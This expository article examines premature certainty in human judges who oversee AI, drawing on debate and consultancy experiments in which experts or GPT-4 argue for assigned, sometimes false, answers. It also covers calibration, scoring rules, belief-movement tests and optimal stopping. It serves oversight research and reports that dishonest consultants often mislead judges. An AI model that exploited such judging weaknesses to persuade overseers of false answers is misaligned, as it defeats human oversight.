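# Premature certainty in human overseers during extended deliberation

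## What it means for an overseer to be certain too early

A person overseeing an AI system is prematurely certain when they are nearly sure of an answer before the evidence justifies it. Suppose a judge has to pick between two answers to a question about a story she has not read. Two experts who have read it each argue for a different answer. Before they begin, she gives each answer a 50% chance. After reading one round of argument, a few paragraphs from each side, she reports a 96% chance that answer A is correct. She then ends the session, so 96% is her final judgment.

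This judge is invented, but her task is real. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people at New York University did the same task, and some of them became confident just as quickly. It is hard to say what she did wrong, if anything. Answer A may be correct, the first round may have contained a quotation that settled the matter, and she may have had good reason not to spend another hour on it. Her certainty was premature if 96% was more confidence than one round of argument could support. Outside a laboratory, nobody knows exactly how much confidence that round could support.

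### Who the overseers are and where their judgments go

An overseer, or judge, is a person whose judgment of an AI system's output helps train the system or decide whether to accept the output. The most familiar kind is the annotator in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes how annotators compare pairs of outputs, their preferences train a reward model (a second model that learns to score outputs as people would), and the reward model guides the training of the main system. Human judgments also inform safety classifiers, benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave.

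*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers the weaknesses of human judges. It assumes that the model knows more about the task than the people rating its outputs, and that the quality of those outputs can be determined in principle but not at a glance. For example, a judge may not be able to tell whether code will run just by reading it. The agenda also covers people who audit AI systems. When automated filters flag suspicious activity, AISI expects a human to confirm any costly response.

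Two arrangements recur in the experiments, debate and consultancy. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems (or two human experts standing in for them) argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Its proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, so that an opponent will usually expose a false claim. In consultancy, a single expert argues for an answer assigned by the experimenters, which may be right or wrong, while the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the expert misleads the judge half the time. Judges in their experiment were less accurate under consultancy than under debate, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes the same result in several later experiments.

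How much the overseer's certainty matters depends on the form of the oversight signal she passes on. A bare choice hides it, because an annotator who prefers one output at 51% gives the same label as one who prefers it at 99%. AISI asks whether training would improve if confident judgments counted for more. That weighting would also give more influence to a person who was sure too soon. In debate, the judge's degree of belief can directly determine the debaters' reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, collect eight votes from an AI judge and split the reward in proportion, so six votes out of eight give one debater 0.75 and the other 0.25. Michael and colleagues scored their human debaters by the logarithm of the judge's final probability. Under that rule, the invented judge's 96% gives the debater for answer A a score of −0.06 and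 the debater for answer B −4.64. If B was correct, the honest debater receives a heavy penalty, and training on this score would push a system away from whatever that debater did.

Calling a judge certain too early assumes that there is something for her to be right about. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes extension, evidence and authority as accounts of what annotators are supposed to provide. If a judge's verdict is evidence about a fact, she can be more certain of that fact than she should be. If her verdict counts because it is hers, as it might on a matter of taste, she can still decide hastily, but it is much less clear what would make her certainty premature.

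### Credence, calibration and two ways of keeping score

A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to a claim. If there are only two possible answers, a credence of 0.96 in A leaves 0.04 for B. An interim credence is one that an overseer reports while evidence is still arriving.

Calibration is the match between credences and how often the claims prove true. A judge who reports 96% confidence on each of a hundred questions is calibrated at that level if 96 of the answers are correct, and badly overconfident if 75 are.

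Some confidence ratings are not credences, which matters when comparing studies. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people choose one of two statements and rate their confidence from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"). Someone with no idea which statement to choose has a credence of 50% in her pick, but she could sensibly rate her confidence 0. The paper reports that judgments rated 85 or more were right 75% of the time, but this ten-point gap does not measure overconfidence as it would if the ratings were probabilities. There is also no agreed threshold for certainty. Michael and colleagues look separately at credences of 95% and over, and at those from 90% to 100%.

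Calibration describes a batch of judgments, while a scoring rule also scores each judgment individually. The Brier score is the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. A credence of 0.96 scores 0.0016 if the claim is true and 0.92 if it is false. The log score is the logarithm of the credence given to the true answer, and scores closer to zero are better. In base 2, which Michael and colleagues use, a credence of 0.96 in the true answer scores −0.06, and a credence of 0.04 scores −4.64.

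| Credence in the chosen answer | Brier, if right | Brier, if wrong | Log score, if right | Log score, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.51 | −1.74 |
| 96% | 0.002 | 0.92 | −0.06 | −4.64 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −6.64 |

Under both the Brier score and the log score, a person does best on average by reporting what she really believes, but the two scores treat extreme confidence differently. Raising her confidence in a wrong answer from 96% to 99% barely changes her Brier score but lowers her log score by two points. Complete certainty in a wrong answer gives a log score of minus infinity.

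### Error, good evidence and early stopping

Being wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient for premature certainty. A judge whose 96% confidence is fully justified will still be wrong once in 25 times, and nobody should hold those errors against her. A judge can also be certain too early and still be right. One debate in the New York experiment was about whether two characters in a story had both felt excitement or both felt alarm. After a single round, the judge went from 50% to 99% for alarm and stopped. The judge explained that a prisoner would logically not be excited to be in a cell, but the opposing debater had quoted the prisoner grinning and had promised more evidence in the next round. The verdict was correct, but it is hard to find anything in that round that justified 99% confidence.

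A high credence is not suspicious in itself, even when the judge reaches it quickly. Moving from 50% to 96% means treating the first round as 24 times more probable if answer A is correct than if it is not (a likelihood ratio of 24), and some quotations are strong enough evidence to justify that. The judge may also not have started from 50%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies people who judge with the help of an AI system that they know is usually, but not always, right. If "usually" means 90% of the time, then evidence with a likelihood ratio below 3 is enough to reach 96%. An observer who sees only the final number cannot tell a gullible judge from one who started with a strong and accurate prior.

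Early stopping is the easiest of the three to mistake for premature certainty, because the two often occur together. Another New York judge, after one round about a character's inner conflict, reported 70%, remarked that no follow-up was likely, and ended the debate. The answer was wrong. Michael and colleagues present this as a highly confident judgment made too soon. The judge does seem to have stopped too soon, but was not certain, since 70% leaves plenty of room for doubt.

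Stopping can also be the right decision. The judges' score in that experiment was

log₂(credence in the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued),

so every further round cost a little. A judge who is at 96%, and whose 96% is justified, expects a log score of about −0.24. Complete certainty would therefore gain her at most 0.24, less than the charge for five more rounds, and if the debaters have little left to say she should leave. AISI makes a related point about time: the best policy is to decide quickly both on very easy questions and on very hard ones, where more thought will not help. One judge of a debate between two AI systems wrote that the argument had become circular and closed it at 65%, which looks like good sense.

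The judge estimates the value of another round from her own credence. Suppose that answers she holds at 96% are correct only 75% of the time. Her average log score on them is then about −1.2, worse than the −1 she would get by reporting 50%. Another round could improve her score a great deal, but she would expect it to add almost nothing. Michael and colleagues set the penalty for each round low enough that a judge at 90% would gain from continuing even if the next round raised her credence by only two points. Their judges still often stopped too soon, which the researchers suspect was because the penalty didn't account for the time and effort of judging another round. If so, some judges stopped because of fatigue rather than false certainty.

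### Four tests of whether certainty was warranted

Researchers have tested whether certainty is warranted by setting the odds themselves, by waiting to learn the truth, by checking whether a person's successive credences are consistent with each other, and by reviewing cases that ended in error. These tests can give different results for the same person, so any figure for how often overseers are certain too early depends on the test used.

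Premature certainty is easiest to identify when the odds are known. An experimenter fills one urn with 70 red balls and 30 blue and another with 30 red and 70 blue, picks an urn by tossing a coin, and draws balls from it one at a time, returning each before the next draw. After one red ball, the probability that this is the mostly red urn is exactly 70%. After two it is 84%, and it takes four reds in a row to pass 96%. A participant who reports 96% after the first red ball is certain too early, whichever urn it turns out to be. The experimenter can show this without waiting for the participant to be wrong or collecting a long record of their judgments.

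The urn leaves out nearly everything that makes oversight difficult. No one can calculate how much more probable a given quotation would be if answer A were correct, and someone who wants to win chose the quotation rather than drawing it at random. In the New York debates, the debaters chose all the text that was revealed, which could be at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. How well a person judges draws from an urn therefore might not predict how well they judge debates.

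Researchers can test judges' credences on real questions by collecting many of them, waiting until the answers are known, and computing calibration or a score. This reveals little about any single judgment, since even a well-calibrated judge is sometimes wrong at 96%. Michael and colleagues draw their calibration curves from the credences at all turns of a session. This gives them more data, but it groups a 96% from the first round with a 96% from the fourth, so the curve can show that judges are too sure but not whether they became sure too early.

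The test also depends on an accurate record of what was true. In one of these debates, about the specialties of two doctors, neither of the answers offered was correct. From the debaters' ratings, Michael and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would match the official answer only about 92.5% of the time, though they allow that the true ceiling may be higher. By that estimate, a judge who understood every story perfectly and always reported 99% confidence would appear six or seven points overconfident. Some questions never get an official answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own aims. The paper predicts that experts will keep disagreeing about some questions of this kind, so a judge's certainty about them can't be checked against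 an outcome.

We can check whether a judge's credences are consistent with each other without knowing the right answer. A judge who expects to be surer after the next round should be surer already, so her credence should not drift or swing in ways she could have predicted. The movement test measures this by comparing how far credences move with how much uncertainty they remove. One New York judge's credence in an answer went from 50% to 65%, then to 25%, 67% and finally 99%, and the answer was wrong. A careful reader of a confusing debate could produce one series like that, but many such series from the same group of judges would be evidence that they overreact to each speech.

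A judge who starts at 50% and reports only one more credence passes the movement test for consistency, whatever the second number is. The invented judge passes with her 96%, and so would a judge who jumped to 99.9% after reading only the debaters' names. In the New York experiment, starting credences lay between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, so the test can detect almost nothing in sessions that ended after one round, which are the most suspicious ones.

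Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy in which the judge had chosen wrongly and tagged the causes, allowing several for each case. In 25% of the wrongly judged debates, the judge had stopped after one round. Medicine has a long tradition of reviewing errors in this way, and one of the faults reviewers look for is called premature closure. A reviewer can notice things that scores don't measure, such as a question the judge should have asked. But the reviewer also knows the outcome, which makes any early decision look rash. The four authors who analysed the errors in this experiment had also taken part in it as debaters or judges.

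The larger weakness is that the review covers only incorrect verdicts. The judge who jumped to 99% on the prisoner's alarm was right, so that debate is not among the 25%. It is one of five human debates that the authors picked at random to print in full, and the only one of the five that ended after a single round. To tell whether stopping after one round was a mistake, we would need to know how many of the correct debates also ended that way. If a quarter did, stopping then did no visible harm, but if only one in twenty did, it was a serious mistake.

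## Theory: how a rational judge's credence moves and when it may stop

A rational judge, in the sense used here, revises her credences by Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds she gives an answer by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. She can expect the next round of a debate to teach her something, but she cannot expect it to raise or lower her credence in an answer on average. If she did, she should have changed her credence already. Her credence is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value.

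In the earlier example of two urns, one 70% red and the other 30% red, drawing a single red ball raised the credence in the mostly red urn to 70%. The probability that the next ball is red is 0.58 (0.7 × 0.7 for the mostly red urn plus 0.3 × 0.3 for the other). A red ball would raise the credence to 84.5%, and a blue ball, with probability 0.42, would lower it to 50%. The average of these two credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.70, which equals the current credence.

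A rational judge can think her credence is more likely to rise than to fall, as long as the possible fall is larger than the possible rise. If she is at 80% and thinks it 90% likely that the next speech will move her up to 85%, she must expect to drop to 35% in the remaining case. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, says people often get this wrong and assume that a rational person can never guess the direction of her next change of mind.

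The rule also limits how often a confident judge should change her mind. As Carlsmith points out, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that one of their credences will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. A judge who gives answer A 96% and answer B 4% should therefore put at most an 8% chance on ever finding them evenly matched, however long the debate goes on, because B would have to climb from 4% to 50%. If judges who report 96% and keep deliberating return to 50% much more often than that, their 96% was too high.

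People can break the rule without noticing, because they see only one of the possible outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* takes an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of accused witches. If a woman fled after an accusation, that was taken as proof of her guilt, and if she stayed, that was also taken as proof, because the devil must have detained her. A judge makes the same mistake if she would take a forceful rebuttal from debater B as a sign of slickness and a feeble one as a sign that B has no case. Either reading might be reasonable alone, but if both would make her surer of A, she should have been surer before B spoke.

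Credence has no expected direction, even though evidence generally leads people towards the truth, because the judge doesn't know which way the truth lies. If the urn is the mostly red one, the expected credence after the second ball is 74%, and if it isn't, 60%. A judge at 70% gives those two cases weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so the average is 70% again.

Pruss (2023) argues that a Bayesian cannot be certain that her credence will rise, but adds that this result fails when evidence arrives continuously, as in an example from Alan Hájek. A cable engineer will come after 8:00 and no later than 16:00, and the customer gives morning and afternoon a 50% chance each. However early he arrives, there will be some moment after 8:00 when he hasn't come yet, and by then the afternoon will have become slightly more likely. The customer can be sure of this rise only because she doesn't have to name the moment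 in advance. The exception doesn't apply to a debate with numbered rounds, where evidence arrives in discrete steps.

Kevin Dorst's objection comes closer to what judges face. He argues that a predictable change of mind can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person can't be sure how to respond to it rationally. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, which rejects his argument, discusses someone who is undecided on two unrelated political claims and knows he will soon become either a Republican, who accepts both, or a Democrat, who rejects both. He can predict that he will grow more confident that the claims are either both true or both false. Much of what debaters offer is ambiguous in Dorst's sense, so his point might excuse some judges. But it wouldn't make their credences good oversight signals, because anyone who knew which way a judge's credence was going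 to drift could improve it before using it.

### Movement should match uncertainty reduction

Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned the no-drift rule into the movement test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence. Uncertainty at credence p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Uncertainty reduction is how much this quantity falls from the first credence to the last. They proved that a rational person's expected movement equals her expected uncertainty reduction, regardless of the kind of evidence she receives or the number of rounds.

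The proof is short. Let p be the credence now and p′ the next one. Movement in this step is (p′ − p)², and uncertainty reduction is p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′). Subtracting the second from the first gives

p′² − 2pp′ + p² − p + p² + p′ − p′² = 2p² − 2pp′ − p + p′ = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The judge already knows p, so (2p − 1) is a fixed number. The expected value of (p − p′) is zero, because a rational judge's expected next credence equals her current one. The difference between movement and reduction therefore has an expected value of zero at every step, and adding up the steps gives the theorem. It still holds when the judge chooses when to end the debate, since she makes that choice before she sees the next speech.

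In the urn example, the expected movement from 70% is 0.029. Uncertainty falls from 0.21 before the draw to an average of 0.181 after it, also a difference of 0.029.

When a credence moves from p to p′, the product (2p − 1)(p − p′) is positive if the move is towards 50% and negative if it is away from 50%. A person whose credence moves too much, on average, keeps retreating from positions she took too confidently, while one whose credence moves too little approaches certainty more steadily than she should, given the evidence.

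Here are two judges who start at 50% and finish at 95% and 90%.

| Successive credences | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Movement minus reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.01 = 0.0725 | 0.25 − 0.0475 = 0.2025 | −0.13 |
| 0.5, 0.95, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.2025 + 0.1225 + 0.09 = 0.415 | 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 | +0.255 |

The theorem is about averages, and rational people produce both kinds of path, so the two rows don't show that the judge in the top row had made up her mind in advance or that the other was easily swayed. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. Suppose the campaign lasts 100 days and an observer rightly starts with 50% credence that he will win. In half of all such campaigns there is no gaffe, and her credence rises gradually to 100%, with a total movement of about 0.003. In the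 other half it drops to zero in a day, and movement averages about 0.5. The mean over all campaigns is 0.25, equal to her initial uncertainty. Someone who saw only a winning campaign might complain that she should have moved the whole way sooner, but *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* argues against that complaint.

A single path therefore can't show too little movement, but it can show too much if its swings are large enough. For a rational judge who starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth, Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement above about 2.07 has less than a 5% chance, and they suspect that the true limit is nearer 1.31. The New York judge who went from 50% to 65%, 25%, 67% and 99%, and was wrong, had a movement of 0.46. Adding the final fall from 99% to zero brings the total to 1.44, which is above the suspected limit but below the proven one.

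With many sessions, researchers can average the difference between movement and reduction and test whether it is zero. Augenblick and Rabin advise against this unless the total movement in the data is at least 3. A rational judge who starts at 50% has an expected movement of at most 0.25 per session, so reaching 3 takes at least a dozen sessions, and detecting a moderate bias takes far more. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who raised every likelihood ratio to the power 1.2. The test detected this bias 23% of the time with 30 series of credences and 62% of the time with 100. Each series had 100 signals, whereas debates have a handful of rounds.

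### Overreading and locking in

There are two quite different ways to become certain too early. A judge may overread the evidence, treating each piece as stronger than it is. Or she may lock in, giving too much weight to what she already believes. Augenblick and Rabin model both by adding exponents to Bayes' rule:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

A rational judge has α = β = 1. A judge with β above 1 reads too much into new evidence. A judge with α above 1 gives too much weight to what they already believe, which the two economists treat as a form of confirmation bias. Suppose three judges each have 80% credence in answer A, which is the correct credence given the evidence so far, and the next speech contains evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 for one answer or the other.

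| Judge | If the evidence favours A | If it favours B | Average next credence | Expected movement minus reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 94.1% | 50% | 80% | 0 |
| Overreads (β = 2) | 98.5% | 20% | 73% | +0.04 |
| Locks in (α = 2) | 98.5% | 80% | 93% | −0.08 |

If the evidence favours A, both biased judges report 98.5%, so nobody could tell them apart. If it favours B, the judge who overreads switches sharply to favouring B, while the judge who has locked in doesn't move. Averaged over many speeches, credence moves too much when a judge overreads and too little when she has locked in.

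Overreading also builds up. Suppose every piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2 and the judge reads it as 4. Starting from 50%, she reports 80% after one piece in favour of A, when 67% is warranted, and 94% after two, when 80% is warranted. With three net pieces for A (three in favour, say, or four in favour and one against), her odds are 64 to 1 when they should be 8 to 1. She then reports 98.5% when 88.9% is warranted, so she is wrong one time in nine rather than the one in 65 she expects.

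The doubling is hypothetical, but people do seem to err in this direction when evidence is weak. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. A debate made up of many small points would then be more likely to cause premature certainty than one that depended on a single decisive quotation.

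Suppose a judge who has locked in, with α = 2, sees the same evidence and reads each piece at its proper strength. The first two pieces favour A and raise her credence in A to 67% and then 89%. The third favours B, but her credence in A still rises to 97%, because squaring her existing odds of 8 to 1 more than makes up for halving them. The warranted credence at that point is 67%. With α above 2, the direction of the first piece determines the direction of every later change.

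Excess movement alone doesn't show that a judge became certain too early, because a judge who partly forgets earlier rounds (α below 1) also moves too much, yet ends up less sure than she should be. Strong locking in can also show up as too much movement instead of too little. This happens when researchers add the true answer to the end of each path, because a judge who locked in on the wrong answer then makes a very large last jump. Anyone comparing studies therefore needs to know whether the paths include the outcome.

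Researchers have reported both patterns in AI systems. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used a related test, which fits a line predicting each change in credence from the credence before it. It found an upward slope, meaning that high credences tended to rise further and low ones to fall, in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject in which a model reasoned step by step. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that five models choosing laboratory experiments instead overreacted to incoming data, most of all to the first batch. The results may differ because the models in the first study were mainly working over their own reasoning, while those in the second were receiving new, noisy measurements. A judge in a debate does some of each. In both studies, another AI model had to infer the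 credences from written reasoning, which is less reliable than asking for a number.

### Judges the test cannot catch

The invented judge who moved to 96% passes the movement test, as would any judge who goes from 50% to a second credence q and stops. Her movement, (q − 0.5)², equals her uncertainty reduction, 0.25 − q(1 − q), and both are 0.2116. They are equal because the difference between them contains the factor (2p − 1), which is zero when the starting credence p is 50%. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge this. Their test would pass a data set in which every move is from 50% to 75%, which plainly violates the no-drift rule.

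A better formula would do little to close this gap. A rational judge would jump from 50% to 99% after reading a decisive quotation, and if she leaves at once, there is no later credence to compare with the 99%. Researchers can tell whether she was too sure only if they know how strong the evidence was or what the right answer is.

Suppose the correct answer is known and is added to each judge's path as a final credence of 0% or 100%. For judges who stop at credence q, the average difference between movement and uncertainty reduction becomes (2q − 1) × (q − the share who are right). If those who stop at 96% are right 75% of the time, the difference is 0.92 × 0.21, or about 0.19, which is easy to detect in a reasonable number of sessions. But adding the answer makes the movement test a calibration test, which requires the same record of correct answers.

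The test misses other faults too. A judge who skips half the speeches and reads the rest correctly will pass, because her credences are right for someone who received only that evidence. A wrong starting credence is also hard to detect. When Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who started at 60% but should have started at 50%, the test flagged them 5% or 6% of the time, about as often as it flags rational people by accident.

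Calibration can miss things that movement reveals. Someone who forgets everything except the latest piece of evidence, and reads that piece correctly, is perfectly calibrated. Her credence still swings back and forth indefinitely without settling. Augenblick and Rabin found a milder real case in a baseball website's win probabilities, which they describe as well calibrated but which moved about 7% less than they should have. (The volunteer forecasters they studied moved about 20% too much.)

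Random errors in reporting can look like overreading. If each stated credence differs from the judge's real one by a random error with standard deviation σ, the errors add 2σ² to the expected surplus at every step. Errors of ten percentage points add 0.02 a step, half the effect of the overreading judge in the table above. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that very large random swings could themselves count as a fault if the person's beliefs really do swing that way. Akke and colleagues prefer to estimate the error and subtract it. An error that makes one report too high doesn't carry over to the next, so random errors tend to make successive changes go in opposite directions, and the strength of this pattern gives an estimate of the noise. Their correction cut the apparent surplus of a simulated rational agent with noisy reports from 0.024 to roughly zero.

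The correction needs two successive changes, so it needs at least three reports from a session. Noise also biases the slope used by He and colleagues towards overreaction, so it may have made the locking in they found look weaker than it was, but it can't have created it.

### When a rational judge may stop

A judge who is free to stop has to decide whether another round is worth the penalty. Michael and colleagues set the penalty at 0.05 points per round so that judges would stop once they expected to learn too little from another. They paid judges by the hour regardless of score, so the points affected only their place on a leaderboard.

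Under a log score like theirs, the natural measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, whereas under a squared-error score it is the variance p(1 − p), as *On the Structure of Information* (2024) explains. For a credence p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A judge who stops at a warranted credence p expects a score of −H(p). In a counterpart to the theorem about movement, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) showed in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* that the expected information from new evidence always equals the expected fall in uncertainty, if both measures come from the same decision problem. So the value of another round, before subtracting its cost, is the reduction in H that the judge expects from it.

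The earlier limit for a judge at 96% can therefore be extended to any credence p. All the remaining rounds together can be worth at most H(p), so at most H(p)/0.05 rounds could be worth holding.

| Credence, if warranted | Bits left to gain | Most rounds that could pay |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.88 | 17 |
| 88% | 0.53 | 10 |
| 96% | 0.24 | 4 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 0.045 | 0 |

A rational judge stops once her credence passes about 99.4%, no matter what she thinks the debaters still have to say. Beyond that level, even a speech that settled the question completely would be worth less than 0.05 bits.

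Most rounds settle much less than that, so she should usually stop well before the ceiling. At a warranted 96%, a round containing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, for either side, is worth 0.046 bits, and she should narrowly decline it. But she has to look more than one round ahead, because a quotation may mean little until the other debater has answered it. Two rounds could then be worth hearing together even though the first is not worth hearing alone.

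All of this assumes that the judge's credence is warranted. Suppose she states 99%, but answers she holds at 99% are correct only 88% of the time. She sees 0.08 bits left to gain, so another round seems worthwhile to her only if it would nearly settle the matter. The real uncertainty is 0.53 bits, more than six times what she sees. If she stops, her average score is −0.81. Of that loss, 0.28 comes from overstating her confidence, and she could avoid it by reporting 88%, without reading any further.

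If she is offered one more round with evidence of likelihood ratio 4, she expects it to be worth 0.012 bits, far less than the 0.05 needed to justify it, so she leaves. Someone who knew that her real accuracy was 88% would value the same round at 0.12 bits, more than twice what is needed. The round would be justified even if she never recognised her overconfidence. If she kept her inflated odds of 99 to 1 and multiplied or divided them by 4, according to which side the evidence favoured, her average score would still improve by 0.14.

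Reducing the penalty per round would remedy this only if the reduction were large. This judge would stay for that round only if the penalty were less than 0.012 bits, about a quarter of the one Michael and colleagues used. A judge who stated 99.9% would need a penalty of around 0.001 bits to stay.

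## Debate experiments that record the judge's credence after every round

An experimenter has to ask for a judge's credence during the argument to detect whether she becomes certain too early. The New York University experiment by Michael and colleagues appears to be the only published study of AI oversight in which human judges gave a credence after every round. Between February and August 2023, they collected 413 sessions, all with human judges. Human experts argued in 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest public model, argued in 87 debates and 76 consultancies.

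### How a session worked

Nineteen people served as judges and experts. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. The questions concerned science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a dataset of comprehension questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that most people had got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that everyone had got right with unlimited time. They also dropped questions that a sentence or two of the story could settle, which removed many of the cases in which a single quotation would have justified near-certainty after one round.

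The judge first read the question and the two answers and gave each answer a credence. The debaters then wrote opening statements of up to 750 characters without seeing each other's. Up to 250 of those characters could be quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine. From the second round on, the debaters took turns, so each could reply to the other. After every round, the judge gave a new credence and chose whether to continue, and could also ask questions. A consultant worked alone and could write twice as much as a debater.

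A judge who stopped a debate after one round therefore left before either debater could expose the other's lies. The threat of exposure may still have kept the debaters fairly honest, since they couldn't know the judge was about to stop.

These judges had more help with calibration than most overseers get. Their screen showed the score they would receive under each answer if it were correct, and they learned the official answer as soon as a session ended. The group also met regularly to review debates that had gone wrong. If these judges were still overconfident, ordinary annotators probably would be too.

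### Accuracy and calibration

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 in a model that allows for differences between judges). The researchers also added consultancies only in June, after the judges had practiced with debates for months.

Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 fooled judges less often. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

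| Condition | Accuracy | Average rounds | Calibration error | Log score without the charge per round | Log score for always reporting the average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 2.7 | 0.11 | −0.76 | −0.63 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | 0.17 | −1.04 | −0.83 |
| AI debate | 78% | 3.8 | 0.16 | −1.01 | −0.76 |
| AI consultancy | 80% | 4.2 | 0.17 | −0.95 | −0.72 |

Michael and colleagues calculated calibration error by sorting the judges' final credences into bins ten points wide and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. The error was 0.11 for human debates and 0.17 for human consultancies. Underconfidence raises this error as well as overconfidence, and chance also adds to it because some bins hold only a few judgments.

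A second analysis used the credences from every turn to determine the direction of the errors. Judges were overconfident in all four conditions when their credences were between 90% and 100%. Below 90%, they were overconfident in human consultancies but underconfident in human debates. In human debates, then, a credence of 80% should have been higher and one of 97% should have been lower.

The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published averages, show how much overconfidence lowered the judges' scores. The first adds back the 0.05 points that judges lost for each round. The second gives the score of a hypothetical judge who picks the same answers but reports the same credence for all of them, equal to the average accuracy for that condition. This judge outscores the real judges in every row. Nobody could have followed this strategy, because the averages weren't known in advance,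 but the comparison shows that the judges lost more by being nearly sure of wrong answers than they gained by being nearly sure of right ones. In human consultancies, they picked the right answer three times out of four and still scored about as badly as someone who always reports 50%, who would score −1.

A judge loses 6.6 points for a wrong verdict at 99% credence, so a handful of these verdicts is enough to have this effect. In human debates, about five fewer of them would have closed the gap between the two columns.

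When judges of human debates finished with a credence of 95% or more, they were right 88% of the time. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk from the same university group, considers such confident errors the most serious, and is content for judges to leave many debates at 50-50 as long as they are right whenever they commit to an answer. Judges who are wrong about one time in eight when most confident fall well short of that standard.

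### How much of the overconfidence faulty questions explain

Some of those errors may not have been the judges' fault. Debaters rated 10% of the official answers as a toss-up and another 3% as probably or definitely wrong, and Michael and colleagues used these ratings to derive their 92.5% ceiling on accuracy.

Suppose that judges who reported 95% or more averaged 98% and were well calibrated. With that ceiling, they would match the official answer 91% of the time, only three points above the observed 88%. The paper doesn't give the number of judgments behind the 88%, but if it was around a hundred, the margin of error is about six points either way, and a three-point gap could easily be due to chance.

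The error review suggests a smaller effect. A ceiling of 92.5% implies that a perfect judge would have been marked wrong in 11 or 12 of the 154 human debates, which is nearly half the number of mistakes judges made. But when the researchers read the debates that judges got wrong, they blamed a bad question in only 13% of them, or about three. They tagged two more as depending on fine shades of meaning and one as needing a large inference beyond the text. Even when the official answer was poor, debaters and judges could often guess what the question writer had in mind. If bad questions affected only three of the 154 verdicts, well-calibrated judges who were 98% sure should have matched the official answer 96% of the time, and the actual judges were overconfident by about eight points.

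The true figure is probably closer to eight than three, because the review examined actual mistakes, while the ceiling relies on general ratings of the questions and assumes that judges have a 50% chance of getting each doubtful one right. Faulty questions also can't account for the overconfidence below 90% in human consultancies, which used the same dataset. They do fit one feature of the human debates, since they would lower accuracy most where judges were most confident and barely change it in the middle of the scale.

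Arguably, the judges should not be excused at all, because the researchers told them to predict which answer the question writer had marked as correct and explained that question writers make mistakes. A judge who knows this and still reports 99% is too sure of which answer was marked correct, however well she has understood the story. This part of her overconfidence would matter less in real oversight, where the overseer wants to know whether the output is right and has no answer key to guess.

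### What the mistaken debates had in common

The 25% of mistaken debates that ended after one round are almost certainly six debates out of 24. An accuracy of 84% leaves about 24 mistakes in 154 debates, and every percentage in the error review for debates matches a whole number of debates out of 24. The further 8% that ended immediately after the judge switched sides are two debates. With so few mistakes, the long-run share made after one round could be anywhere from about 12% to 45%.

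Michael and colleagues don't report how many correct verdicts also came after one round, but they do report that human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Whatever the shape of the distribution, this means that at most about 30% of debates ended after one round.

The published figures don't establish that early stopping made judges less accurate. Six verdicts given after one round were wrong, but the error rate depends on how many debates ended that early. If as many as 30% did, then 46 debates ended after one round and the error rate was 13%, slightly below the average for all debates. If the lengths followed a rough bell curve, the number was about 21 and the error rate was 29%, about twice the rate for longer debates. The second guess is more plausible, but even then the difference could be chance.

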